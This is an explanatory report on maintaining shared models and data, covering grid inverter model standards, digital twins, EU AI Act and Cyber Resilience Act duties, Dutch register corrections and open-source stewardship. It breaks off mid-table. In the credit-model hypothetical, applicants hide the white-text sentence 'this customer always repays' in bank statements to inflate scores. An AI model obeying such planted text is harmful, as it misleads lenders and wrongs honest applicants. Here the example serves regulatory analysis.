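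Even correct settings don't help if the simulation can't represent what goes wrong. The usual software for studying a large grid calculates smoothed values of voltage and current, so it misses some of the very fast events that make inverters disconnect. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) models can show these events because they calculate the actual waveform, but they need far more computing power, as well as people trained to use them.

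The standards also had gaps. The 2014 rules on checking power station models covered only large stations, above roughly 100 MW in the eastern grid, which left out many solar plants. They generally required a new check only every ten years. A region's planners also had to compare the shared model with a real disturbance at least once every two years, but each disturbance tests only the models of nearby plants. If a region has 200 plants and each comparison tests ten at random, five comparisons over ten years will cover at most a quarter of them.

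NERC had first tried advice, telling owners of its concerns in several reports and alerts, but it found that they were not following its voluntary recommendations. RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters' Information Not Up to Date* reports that only 7% of owners gave planners both a standard model and one specific to the manufacturer, as recommended. In May 2025 NERC issued its strongest kind of alert, which owners had to answer, but there was no penalty for ignoring the recommended actions. Advice that only conscientious owners follow achieves little, because one careless owner can spoil the predictions for a whole area, as in Varian's weakest-link case.

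### What the new standards change

FERC had already directed NERC in October 2023 to write mandatory standards for inverter-based plants. Order No. 901, *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (2023), requires them to cover data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and performance. The standards are due to be in force by 2030.

The first group of standards covers how plants must behave in a disturbance and requires recorders to capture what they do. FERC had approved the whole group by July 2025, according to *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (Henry, 2026). On 19 February 2026, FERC approved new versions of the modelling standards. NERC had until 4 November 2026 to submit the last group, on planning and operational studies. One standard in that group, the revised planning standard TPL-001-6, was being balloted in April and May, according to the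 New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026).

FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) describes new modelling rules in which MOD-026 absorbs MOD-027 and distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms that the model matches the plant's design and settings, while validation compares the model's behaviour with measurements. Verification would catch a factory default that differs from the file, but it would miss a simulation that leaves out the fast events. To find that error, planners need recordings of the plant in a real disturbance.

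NERC's *Consideration of FERC Order 901 Directives* (2025) explains that the rules also let planners report a faulty plant model to its owner when they find that the shared model does not match an event. The owner must then deal with the fault. The specialists who warned the western council before 1996 could not require this of the companies whose data they doubted.

Owners of inverter-based plants of at least 20 megavolt-amperes, connected at 60 kilovolts or more, must now register with NERC, which brings them under its standards. NERC expected this to add 491 owners to the existing 1,343. The data standard, MOD-032, was among the first that NERC proposed to apply to them, according to Mondaq's *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs*.

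The owner of an inverter-based plant must supply an electromagnetic transient (EMT) model of it, unless the plant was in operation before the standard takes effect and its manufacturer no longer supports such a model. Six grid operators objected to this exemption. They argued that it passes the burden to planners, who know less about the plant and have no access to it. They also feared that manufacturers would have less reason to keep supporting old equipment. NERC replied that an owner without the manufacturer's help would need expensive tests that deliberately stress the plant and could endanger the grid. It suggested using a generic model with settings from similar plants.

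FERC sided with NERC but noted that owners must document the lack of support. This is reasonable when a plant's manufacturer has gone out of business and can no longer answer questions. But the generic model describes how a typical plant behaves, and the Odessa disturbance involved plants that did not behave as planners expected. Owners of new plants can avoid the problem by requiring model support for the life of the plant in the purchase contract, as NERC recommends.

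Texas shows some early signs of improvement. Disturbances in which inverter-based plants failed to keep running stayed below 500 MW throughout 2025, according to *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026), from a working group of ERCOT, the state's grid operator. But wind turbines were still switching off for long-known reasons, and some plants measured frequency wrongly during faults. A single year's improvement may be luck, and it is weak evidence that the models are accurate, because a plant can behave well while its model is wrong.

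### What counts as a digital twin

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine gave a widely used definition of a digital twin in a 2023 report. A digital twin mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a natural, engineered or social system. Data from the real system keep it up to date, it can make predictions, and people use it to make decisions that have value. The Academies regard the two-way link as central, meaning that measurements change the model and the model's predictions change what people do to the real system.

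The western grid model of 1996 met most of this definition. It described a real system and made predictions, and operators used it to decide how much power to send to California. But measurements of the grid's behaviour rarely changed it, which is why it could stay wrong for so long. The definition requires a twin to be updated but doesn't specify who must do it. Two British projects have assigned that responsibility differently.

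### A shared map of buried pipes

The National Underground Asset Register is a digital map of buried pipes and cables in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Without it, a crew planning to dig up a road has to ask each owner for records, which arrive at different times and in different formats. The government estimates that diggers across the UK hit a pipe or cable about 60,000 times a year, at a cost of £2.4 billion. The register shows where pipes and cables are but does not predict anything, so under the Academies' definition it is a shared dataset that a twin could use.

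The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides for duties on companies that own pipes or cables under streets to enter their records in the National Underground Asset Register and keep them current. It also lets the government charge owners for running the register and fine those that break the rules. The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations, including what owners must upload and when.

Records can be inaccurate even when owners upload them as required. The register puts records from hundreds of owners into a common format, but the owners remain responsible for the content. A drawing from 1965 may give a pipe's distance from a kerb that the council has since moved, and converting the drawing to a digital map keeps the error. Crews therefore still have to use detectors and dig carefully, even where the map shows nothing. Solar plant owners could likewise submit a complete file with the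 wrong settings.

There is much less evidence on the register's data quality than on that of the grid models, for which NERC published match rates for each setting. The government's best-known forecast is of about £400 million a year in benefits, which doesn't measure the register's accuracy. The number of owners who have joined indicates how much the map covers, but not whether it shows the pipes in the right places.

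Ordinary roadworks could supply the missing measurements. People dig roughly four million holes a year in the UK. If crews measured the position of one pipe in 1% of those holes and reported it, the register would gain 40,000 checks a year. Its steward could then tell users that, say, one owner's water pipes usually lie within 20 centimetres of the mapped position and another's within a metre. Crews would need a quick way to report their findings, and perhaps an obligation to do so, like the one Dutch public bodies have for some official registers.

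### A twin for floods

The Climate Resilience Demonstrator (CReDo) comes closer to the Academies' definition because it makes predictions. It began in 2021 as part of Britain's National Digital Twin programme. Anglian Water, the telecoms company BT and the electricity distributor UK Power Networks combined data on their networks in the east of England to see how a flood at one company's site could affect the others. For example, a flooded substation might cut off power to a pumping station that is dry, which none of the companies could have worked out from its own maps.

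The companies supply the data and have to update them, but they took part voluntarily. Unlike American power stations, which must report changes under MOD-032, they have no legal duty to do so. The project team and its academic partners built the model and checked it with the companies' engineers. They also relied on the engineers' judgement to estimate how likely equipment was to fail in a given depth of water, because there were few records of real failures.

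CReDo is good evidence that three companies can combine sensitive data, but much weaker evidence that the resulting model predicts failures correctly. The public demonstration used invented data to protect the real networks, so outsiders could see how the tool worked but could not test its accuracy. Recordings from 1996 exposed errors in the western grid model, but a severe flood may strike the same district only once in decades. The companies could learn sooner from smaller floods if, at each flood warning, they listed the sites they expected to fail and then compared the list with what happened.

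Updates would still depend on each company remembering that the others use its data. If the electricity company raised a substation above flood level and forgot to report it, the water company might spend its budget on a backup generator for a pumping station that was no longer at risk, and leave another without one.

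## What does the law require, and of whom?

No law makes the companies behind the flood twin tell one another when their networks change. In the European Union, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act create legal duties for some other shared models, or soon will. In the United States, bank supervisors publish guidance on how banks should check their models, including those they buy.

Most of the European duties do not apply yet. The AI Act's strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for these systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

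| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act: high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting exploited flaws and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties | 11 December 2027 |
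| Current US guidance on banks' models | 17 April 2026 |

### A credit model that drifts

Suppose a research lab publishes a general-purpose language model under an open-source licence. A software firm fine-tunes it to read a loan applicant's bank statements and estimate the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. The firm sells the program under its own name to twelve lenders, nine in the EU and three in the United States. All twelve run it on their own computers.

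Then a popular app starts paying people's wages daily instead of monthly. The model has learned to treat many small payments as a sign of casual work, so it gives app users with steady jobs worse scores, and the lenders turn more of them away. A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so it can't see the mistake in its loan records. It might still notice that it is rejecting more people than last year.

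### Who counts as the provider?

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Here the provider is the software firm, and the lenders are deployers, the Act's word for organisations that use a system in their work.

The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, gives three ways another company can later become the provider. It can put its own name on a high-risk system, although a contract can leave the duties with the original provider. It can substantially modify a high-risk system. Or it can use a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose, for example by using a general office assistant to rank job applicants. The original provider is then no longer responsible for that system, but it has to give the new provider technical documentation, access for testing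 and a description of known faults. It does not have to provide these if it clearly stated beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

A modification is substantial if the firm did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. If the firm planned and assessed regular retraining before the first sale, it can retrain without repeating the assessment, much as American makers of medical devices can under a plan approved in advance.

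A lender has less freedom. Suppose one of the nine stops waiting and retrains the program on its own recent applicants. If this counts as a substantial modification, the lender becomes the provider and needs a new assessment, so it has a good reason to keep using the drifting version. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) finds no direct duty for a company to tell the original provider that it has modified a system. The other eleven lenders might therefore never hear about the problem or the repair.

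A separate test determines whether the software firm also takes on the duties of a provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under guidelines from 2025, the firm does so only if its changes used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose the lab trained its model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the firm added 100 million tokens of bank statements. If computing power rises in proportion to the amount of text, the firm would have needed 50,000 times as much text to reach the threshold. Even above the threshold, the firm's duties would cover only its own modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Few firms that fine-tune a model will take on the lab's duties, but this firm is still the provider of the credit program.

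### Monitoring after the sale

Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*). This duty probably won't apply to any system until December 2027, because the EU postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, though not Article 72 itself. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

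Deployers have duties too, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. They must monitor the system as its instructions describe and inform the provider "where relevant". They must also ensure that any input data they control suit the system's purpose. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the EU's existing rules on their internal governance.

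So the firm has to analyse performance data, but it isn't clear that any lender has to send it. A lender that has seen a small rise in rejections can easily decide that this isn't relevant. *Article 26*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires deployers to use a system according to its instructions, so the firm could solve the problem by asking in those instructions for monthly counts of applications and rejections.

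Once the firm has reason to think the program no longer meets the Act's requirements, it must correct, disable or recall the program and tell the lenders. One requirement is an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the program's life. The Act gives no number, so the firm and a lender could disagree for months about whether the program has become inaccurate enough to need correcting.

Schnurr gives a hospital example in which nobody seems to have broken a rule. One supplier recalibrates a surgical risk score, as planned, and the score becomes more accurate for elderly patients. A second supplier's patient alarm on the ward uses that score to set its threshold. The alarm may get worse although nobody has changed it, and the change to the score probably doesn't count as a substantial modification. Article 72 requires providers to analyse how their system interacts with other AI systems,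 but again only "where relevant".

The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market on 2 December 2027 from these rules unless their design later changes significantly. The European Union confirmed in July that the exemption also covers new copies of an old model. If the firm sells its first copy in 2026 and never changes the program, it can still sell copies in 2030 without monitoring them. Retraining might end the exemption, depending on whether regulators regard it as a significant change of design, so the firm has a reason not to retrain a drifting model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

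### The written agreement

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. In July the EU made breaches of this duty subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

People who publish tools or components under an open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The lab's model is general-purpose, so on a literal reading the lab and the firm need an agreement. But the firm downloaded the model without speaking to anyone, and the lab may have thousands of users like it. Under another article, publishers of open models generally don't have to write technical documentation for the companies that build on them. The lab could therefore have to make an agreement with the firm about information that the lab otherwise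 has no duty to write down.

The software firm couldn't avoid its own duties by releasing the program as open source. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones.

### A security flaw in the same model

Now suppose some applicants discover that the model gives them a better score if they hide the sentence "this customer always repays" in white text on a bank statement. This is probably a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act, because someone can exploit it to attack the lenders. The Act covers software that customers install, as the lenders did here, but generally not a service that the supplier runs entirely on its own computers.

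Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II* reproduces the manufacturer's duties. The software firm must take care that components from other people, including free ones, do not make its product insecure. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must report the flaw to the component's maintainer, repair it in its own product, and share any fix it has written. These duties start in December 2027. The Act doesn't say outright that a model's weights are a component, but if they are, the firm will have to tell the lab about the trick.

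The duty to report attacks has already started. According to the text of Article 14 in Prighter's *Chapter 2*, a manufacturer that learns that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also inform the affected users. The reports go through a single platform described in ENISA's *CRA SRP Factsheet* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the reporting duty covers old products, even those the manufacturer no longer supports, whereas the duty to handle vulnerabilities ends with the support period. If a firewall maker learned in October 2026 that attackers had used the PHP flaw against a ten-year-old model sold in Europe, it would have to report the attack but not repair the firewall.

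The Act gives open-source projects lighter rules. Cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* defines an "open-source software steward" as an organisation that gives sustained support to specific open-source software intended for commercial use, and keeps that software viable. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws in software it helps to develop. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* notes that it does not need the CE mark that manufacturers put on their products. The authorities also cannot fine it. The PHP Foundation appears to be a steward, but an unpaid individual such as libxml2's former maintainer is not, because only an organisation can be one.

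A manufacturer may also have nobody to report to. In *Upstreaming patches and the Cyber Resilience Act*, Huehn asks what a company should do with its fix if the original project has vanished or has been silent for years. The lawyers Huehn heard discuss this tended to favour publishing a repaired copy elsewhere. This would meet the duty to share, but other users of the abandoned component would still have to find the copy.

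None of this helps the people who are paid daily. The Act does not require anyone to report drift, because drift is not a weakness that an attacker exploits. It requires the firm to warn the authorities within a day if an applicant cheats the model, but requires nothing if the model wrongly rejects thousands of honest applicants.

### Models that American banks buy

For fifteen years, American bank supervisors worked from guidance known as SR 11-7. It told banks to validate the models they bought as well as those they built, to compare a purchased model's predictions with their own results, and to plan for the seller ending support. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) replaced it, and two other agencies issued the same text. The agencies also withdrew several other documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model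 Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The new guidance still deals with purchased models. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), as saying that the guidance discusses vendors' products, "including validation of these products". Under the guidance, a bank should match the effort to its size and the model's risk. Because the guidance is not law, supervisors can't punish a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act against unsafe practices.

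Suppose the three American lenders are a bank with $200 billion in assets, a bank with $5 billion and an online lender that is not a bank. The guidance clearly matters to the first, but sources differ on the second. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* says it applies to banks with more than $30 billion, while the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says it applies to every institution the agency supervises and will be "most relevant" to those above that size. The guidance does not cover the online lender.

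The guidance also excludes AI agents and generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and the like. According to Patomak, it covers other AI models. The credit program began as a generative language model. If the firm altered it to return only a number, a bank could reasonably treat it as an ordinary scoring model. If it writes a paragraph about each applicant, the guidance probably doesn't cover it, although the drift is the same. Even then, the large bank could not ignore the problem, because the same agencies told banks in 2023 that outsourcing work does not reduce their responsibility for it.

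One binding rule does deal with drift. Under Regulation B, which implements the federal law against discrimination in lending, a lender may use a credit scoring system that treats an applicant's age as a predictor of repayment only if someone periodically revalidates the system and adjusts it to keep it predictive. A lender that bought the system must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. If the firm's program took age into account, these requirements would apply to all three American lenders, including the one that isn't a bank.

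### Who must act on the drift?

The table shows who would have to deal with the daily wages under each set of rules, assuming the AI Act's exemption for old systems does not apply.

| Task | AI Act, from December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The firm and the nine EU lenders | Nobody | Each bank |
| Report | The lenders, "where relevant" | Nobody | Depends on the contract |
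| Decide and fix | The firm, if accuracy is no longer appropriate | Nobody | The bank decides whether to limit or stop its use; repairs depend on the contract |
| Distribute | The firm | Nobody | Depends on the contract |
| Adopt | The lenders, if the instructions require it | Nobody | Each bank decides |

The lab does not appear in the table. No lender has to warn another, even though a rise in rejections at all twelve would be much stronger evidence than a rise at one. If the nine European lenders reported the problem, the AI Act would not clearly oblige the firm to tell its American customers. The duties in the AI Act column do not apply until December 2027.

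### Upstream, downstream or by contract?

The best argument for placing duties on the firm that trained the model is that it can find and fix the cause of the drift once, instead of leaving twelve lenders to look for it separately. Varian's analysis of total effort supports this if the firm can do the work most cheaply. The firm also knows how it trained the model, which a lender would have to guess.

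The argument is weaker further up the chain, because the lab doesn't know that anyone uses its model for credit and has never seen a bank statement from any of the twelve. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, warns that suppliers who face uncertain or excessive duties may refuse to let anyone use their products in high-risk systems. A lab that earns nothing from its model could stop publishing it.

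One argument for placing duties downstream is that lenders deal directly with the applicants. A lender sees its rejections rise, knows its local market and can stop using the program the same day. Its check is also independent of the firm, which has a reason to overlook failures in its own product. American supervisors have relied on this reasoning since 2011. But a lender with forty applications a month can't tell drift from chance, and under the AI Act a lender that repairs its own copy may take on all the duties of a provider.

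The case for contracts is that the parties know better than a legislator what each of them can do. A contract can name the data a lender sends each month and the number of days the firm has to respond, details too specific for a law that also covers exam marking and border control. Schnurr proposes that each company deal only with its direct suppliers, which then get what they need from their own suppliers. Suppose ten providers use the same three suppliers, and each supplier has four suppliers of its own. If every provider needed an agreement with every company above it, there would be 150 agreements, compared with 42 under Schnurr's proposal.

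Schnurr also distinguishes information a supplier sends unprompted from information a customer requests. Updates belong in the first group, because a customer can't ask about a change it hasn't heard of. A contract that only required the supplier to answer questions would not have helped the hospital whose alarm got worse.

A warning sent along a chain of companies stops at the first one that fails to pass it on. A small lender may also have to accept whatever contract the firm offers. Schnurr wrote both papers for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a research body whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and some members gave support or comments. Large suppliers would benefit from a rule that limited their duties to direct customers. The proposal may still be right, and its main practical point is hard to dispute, since a company can't sign an agreement with another company it can't identify.

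The contract between the firm and its lenders is the natural place to settle the details of handling drift, because it already exists and each side holds half of the evidence. The law could help by requiring them to exchange some results, so that they could not negotiate away a lender's duty to report those results or the firm's duty to consider them.

The lab has no contract with anyone. It would make little sense to require it to retrain its model because wages in someone else's market are now paid daily. The law could reasonably require it to keep an address for fault reports and publish the faults it knows about, which is close to what the Cyber Resilience Act requires of stewards. The AI Act has no equivalent to the steward role.

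## Which governance arrangements have worked?

Most of the European duties have not yet taken effect, but some other arrangements for maintaining shared data and software have existed for decades. An arrangement works if it helps people find or fix faults sooner, or if the service continues after its steward leaves. Having a committee is not evidence of either. Grid recordings clearly meet this test, because they exposed wrong models of American power stations. Nobody has yet shown that hospitals in a monitoring registry find faults sooner than other hospitals.

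### The Dutch duty to report errors

The Netherlands has ten key registers, which are official databases of people, addresses, companies, vehicles and so on. A public body that needs a fact from one of them generally has to use the official version. If it doubts that fact, it usually has a "report-back duty" to tell the register's steward.

The Dutch large-scale map shows buildings, roads and ditches to within 20 centimetres. According to Statisfact's *Evaluatieonderzoek BGT* (2024), an evaluation for the Dutch government, a public body with reasonable doubt about whether the map is correct or complete must tell the Kadaster, the land registry agency, and give its reasons. The source holder, the body responsible for that part of the map, must then deal with the report. The law mostly gave this role to the bodies with the most use for the data, so the railway company ProRail maintains the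 railways on the map and the water boards maintain the dikes. Source holders pay for the upkeep themselves, and they have less reason than most to wait for someone else to do it because they need the map for their own work.

Municipalities maintain the Dutch population register. If a letter from the tax office to a man in Utrecht comes back unopened, and the office has good grounds to think he has moved, it must report this to the city. Utrecht then has five working days to say whether it has corrected the address or marked it as under investigation. Public bodies have had this duty to report since 2010, as van Straaten, Gloudemans and colleagues (2015) explain in *Belemmeringen bij de afhandeling van terugmeldingen op de BRP*, a study for the Interior Ministry.

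The ministry and ICTU, a government IT organisation, published the number of reports for each register in *Kwaliteitsinformatie Stelsel van Basisregistraties 2021* (2022).

| Register | Reports in 2020 | Reports in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 24,280 | 37,518 |
| Companies (including other signs of a change) | about 19,500 | about 18,000 |
| Addresses and buildings | 14,425 | 10,404 |
| Large-scale map | 5,957 | 8,885 |
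| Vehicles | 3,003 | 2,510 |
| Soil and groundwater | 54 | 107 |

The duty applies to every public body, but the tax office, the benefits agency UWV and the health ministry agency CIBG sent two-thirds of the population reports in 2021.

The reports cover only a small part of the errors. A 2021 survey found that 97.4% of residents lived at their registered address, so about 455,000 did not. Even if each of the 37,518 reports had been correct and about a different person, they would have covered only 8% of these people. Municipalities also receive reports by phone, letter and email, which van Straaten and colleagues estimate make up about three-quarters of all reports. If that was still true in 2021, the total would have been about 150,000, enough to cover at most a third of the wrong addresses.

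Comparing databases would not have found most of these errors. In the same year, 99.95% of residents had an address that matched the register of addresses. A person who has moved away can still be registered at an address that exists, so only someone who tries to reach them there will notice the error.

### Reports without the staff to check them

The Dutch experience partly supports the objection that requiring people to report faults achieves little if nobody has time to investigate. Two in three of the 45 municipalities that van Straaten and colleagues interviewed did not always have enough staff for address investigations, which often involve a visit to the house. Some met the five-day deadline for replying to reports by marking them as under investigation before anyone had read them properly. The national reporting system recorded 13% of completed investigations as closed within a week,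 which the researchers considered too fast for a real investigation.

Municipalities investigated 86% of reports from the ten organisations that reported most, and they finished about 80% of investigations within three months. The large-scale map has a much looser target of 18 months, which source holders met for 87.6% of reports in 2021.

Better reports also make a small staff more effective. Many reports contained little more than "mail returned" and listed no contact person. The share of reports that led to an investigation ranged from 72% for one health insurer to 98% for the municipality of Venlo. Suppose a town receives 200 reports and can investigate only 100. Half of the 200 come from a source that is right 90% of the time, and half from one that is right 50% of the time. Investigating them in random order would correct about 70 addresses, while starting with the better source would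 correct 90. Only one of the 45 municipalities used a checklist to sort its reports.

The government has since added central help. Under a law described in the official gazette, Staatscourant (2023), large organisations such as the tax office can report doubtful addresses to the minister, whose staff support the municipalities. A false report wastes an official's time and can also lead to a mark against the address, which the gazette warns can seriously harm the person who lives there.

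The clearest measured improvement came after RvIG, the agency that runs the population register, took the simple step of sharing lists of the differences between that register and the register of addresses. It began doing so in April 2024, and about a year later the number of differences had almost halved (RvIG, 2025). RvIG was reporting on its own work and had no comparison group, but the timing makes it likely that sharing the lists helped. The share of people living at their registered address also rose, from 96.3% in the previous survey to 97.4% in 2021, but it is harder to credit the report-back duty with this. The rise was too large to be chance, but the 2021 survey took place during the pandemic.

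### What the auditors criticised

In 2014, the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer) recommended that the government create a central contact point with the authority to get errors corrected. The office's follow-up (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2017) recorded "no action" on its proposal to give the national ombudsman this role. *Grip op gegevens* (2019) found that the government had not fully carried out any of the 2014 recommendations that the office re-examined.

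In one case, a woman spent years receiving fines for cars that weren't hers. She contacted the tax office, the vehicle agency and the agency that collects fines, but each looked only for an error in its own system. Each register had a steward, but nobody was responsible for faults that crossed between registers. The auditors also found that agencies could rarely correct data retroactively, because other agencies had already made decisions based on the error.

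The auditors praised the website where anyone can report a mistake on the official maps and track the report. In November 2020 the Interior Ministry told parliament, in *Modernisering Gemeentelijke Basisadministratie persoonsgegevens (GBA)* (2020), that it was setting up a central contact point for errors, six years after the auditors first asked for one.

### The time zone database

Nearly every phone and server uses the time zone database to work out local time. Governments sometimes change their clocks with only a few days' notice, so an old copy soon becomes wrong. Arthur David Olson, who worked at the US National Institutes of Health, ran the database for about 25 years with the help of volunteers, especially Paul Eggert.

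On 30 September 2011, Astrolabe, a company that sells astrology software, sued both men, claiming that the database contained historical data copied from its atlas. A week later, Olson closed the mailing list and took the files offline. Volunteers started a temporary list. On 14 October, ICANN, the nonprofit that runs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), took over the hosting. Astrolabe dropped the case in February 2012.

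The handover took only about a week, partly because Olson was close to retirement and members of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, had already drafted a procedure for replacing him. The Task Force published it in February 2012 as RFC 6557. Under it, a single coordinator decides on changes after hearing from members of the mailing list. The Task Force's steering group appoints the coordinator, guided by the members' views, and names a successor when necessary. It also hears appeals as a last resort, but anyone who appeals must show that a decision was materially wrong and did material harm.

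The coordinator can therefore act while others still disagree. PHP's security team could not do this before it moved to majority decisions. Users who dislike a decision can publish their own version, because the data are in the public domain. Some did so after Eggert merged zones whose clocks had agreed since 1970.

The database still gets quick corrections. On 23 March 2023, Lebanon's government announced that it would delay the start of summer time, due three days later. The coordinator published an update within a day. The government then changed its mind, and a second update restored the old rule on 28 March. A phone that installed only the first update would have shown the wrong time for weeks. RFC 6557 sets out who decides on changes and who distributes them, but phone makers and their customers still have to install the updates.

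### Orphaned packages in Debian and CRAN

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers assemble from tens of thousands of packages. A maintainer who wants to stop can declare a package orphaned. Debian then adds it to a public list, and a quality assurance group looks after it until someone adopts it. Users can run a command that lists the orphaned packages on their own computers. The npm study suggested that such notices prompt some users to find a replacement.

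Some maintainers disappear without saying anything, so Debian introduced a salvage procedure in 2018. A volunteer publicly announces a plan to take over a neglected package. If the maintainer doesn't object within 21 days, the volunteer can submit a new version, which waits at least another seven days before release. The procedure depends on someone volunteering, and an orphaned package that nobody wants may stay in Debian for years with only occasional repairs.

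CRAN, the main collection of packages for the statistics language R, puts more pressure on maintainers. It regularly tests every package, including with new versions of R. If a package fails, CRAN gives the maintainer a deadline, often about two weeks away. If the maintainer doesn't respond, CRAN archives the package. People can still download old versions, but not with the usual installation command. CRAN may also archive other packages that depend on it.

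In October 2022 CRAN threatened to remove isoband, a small package for drawing contour lines. The popular graphics package ggplot2 depended on it, and many other packages depended on ggplot2, so more than 4,000 packages were at risk. The developers of isoband fixed the problem before the deadline. The threat probably sped up the repair, but it also made thousands of people worry about a fault they hadn't caused.

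Removing a package can disrupt its users' work. A biologist who wants to repeat last year's analysis on a new computer may find that CRAN has removed one of the packages she needs because it failed a test on a type of computer she has never used. On npm, an abandoned package normally stays available. CRAN's rule suits packages whose faults could give wrong results without warning, but it is harsh on those that only fail a technical check.

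A successor also needs the accounts that deliver new versions to users. *Who can ship the next release if the maintainer leaves?* (Robertson, 2026) describes what happened to PHP_CodeSniffer, a tool that checks the style of PHP code. In December 2023 Juliette Reinders Folmer could change its code but had no login for two of the services that distributed it. Squizlabs, the company that owned the project, declined her request to transfer it, so she continued the work in a copy. The package kept its name on the service that most PHP developers use, so their programs could still find new versions. Robertson, who had chosen the project for funding at a former employer, recommends that projects practise a handover before they need one. The Linux kernel project's published plan sets out when its maintainers must start a handover and when they must tell everyone else what will happen next.

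### When users take over

EPANET simulates the flow of water and the spread of chemicals through a network of pipes. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first released it in 1993, and engineers worldwide use it, often inside commercial programs. After a small update in 2008, the agency published no new version for twelve years.

EPANET's code was in the public domain, so users could continue developing it without the EPA's permission. A group called Open Water Analytics collected corrections that engineers had been making to their own copies, and released version 2.1 in 2016. The group then worked with the EPA on version 2.2, which the agency released as its own in 2020. EPANET's original author, Lewis Rossman, had retired from the agency but wrote much of the new code.

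Version 2.2 fixed a fault that, in some simulations, could create or lose part of a chemical as it moved through the pipes. If 100 grams of a contaminant entered a network and the program accounted for only 90, a utility might warn too few customers. Users could have fixed this at any time after 2008, but for years they had no shared place to put the repair. Even after 2016, a utility that accepted only the EPA's official version had to wait until 2020.

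EPANET and the time zone database may give too favourable an impression, because people write about projects that survived. Suppose 100 projects with a succession rule and 100 without one lose their steward, and 30 in each group survive. Someone who studied only the survivors would find 30 successful projects with a rule, although the rule had made no difference. Both projects also had unusual advantages. Eggert already knew the time zone data thoroughly, and EPANET had its original author and many users who could program.

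Debian and CRAN are more useful for answering this objection, because their rules apply to every package and they keep records of the packages that nobody took over. Researchers could count how many orphaned packages found a new maintainer within a year and compare the result with similar packages on npm, which has no such procedure. Until someone does this, the case for succession rules is mainly that they take little effort. RFC 6557 is only a few pages long, and the lawsuit showed that a steward can disappear within a week.

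### Pooled money

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for repairs, tests, documentation and audits, such as PHP's, for open-source software that many others depend on. By late 2024 it had committed more than €23 million to about 60 projects. Politicians and software groups discussed a similar fund for the European Union in January 2026, according to the February newsletter of the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects.

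Alpha-Omega, a programme within OpenSSF, began in 2022 with $5 million from Microsoft and Google. Much of its money pays for people. For example, a grant to the Python Software Foundation funded a full-time security developer, so someone could handle reports as a job rather than in the evenings.

Funders can list what their grants bought, but it is much harder to tell how much sooner faults were found or fixed as a result. Projects that win grants are often better organised and might have improved anyway. A funder could learn more by comparing projects that only just won a grant with those that narrowly missed one. If both groups took 60 days to fix a serious flaw before the grants, and the funded group now takes 30 days while the other takes 55, the grants probably cut the time by about 25 days.

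The need for repairs has grown quickly. Poireault (2026) reports in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that OpenSSL's developers were receiving roughly 70 security reports and enquiries a month by August 2026, up from about nine. If each takes three hours to assess, assessing them alone has grown from 27 hours of work a month to 210, which is more than one full-time job. The curl project stopped paying for reports in January because so many were worthless, but its lead developer has since come to value AI tools for finding flaws.

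Companies announced at least five joint projects in response between May and July 2026:

| Project | Announced by | Month |
|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | May |
| Athena | Chainguard | June |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | June |
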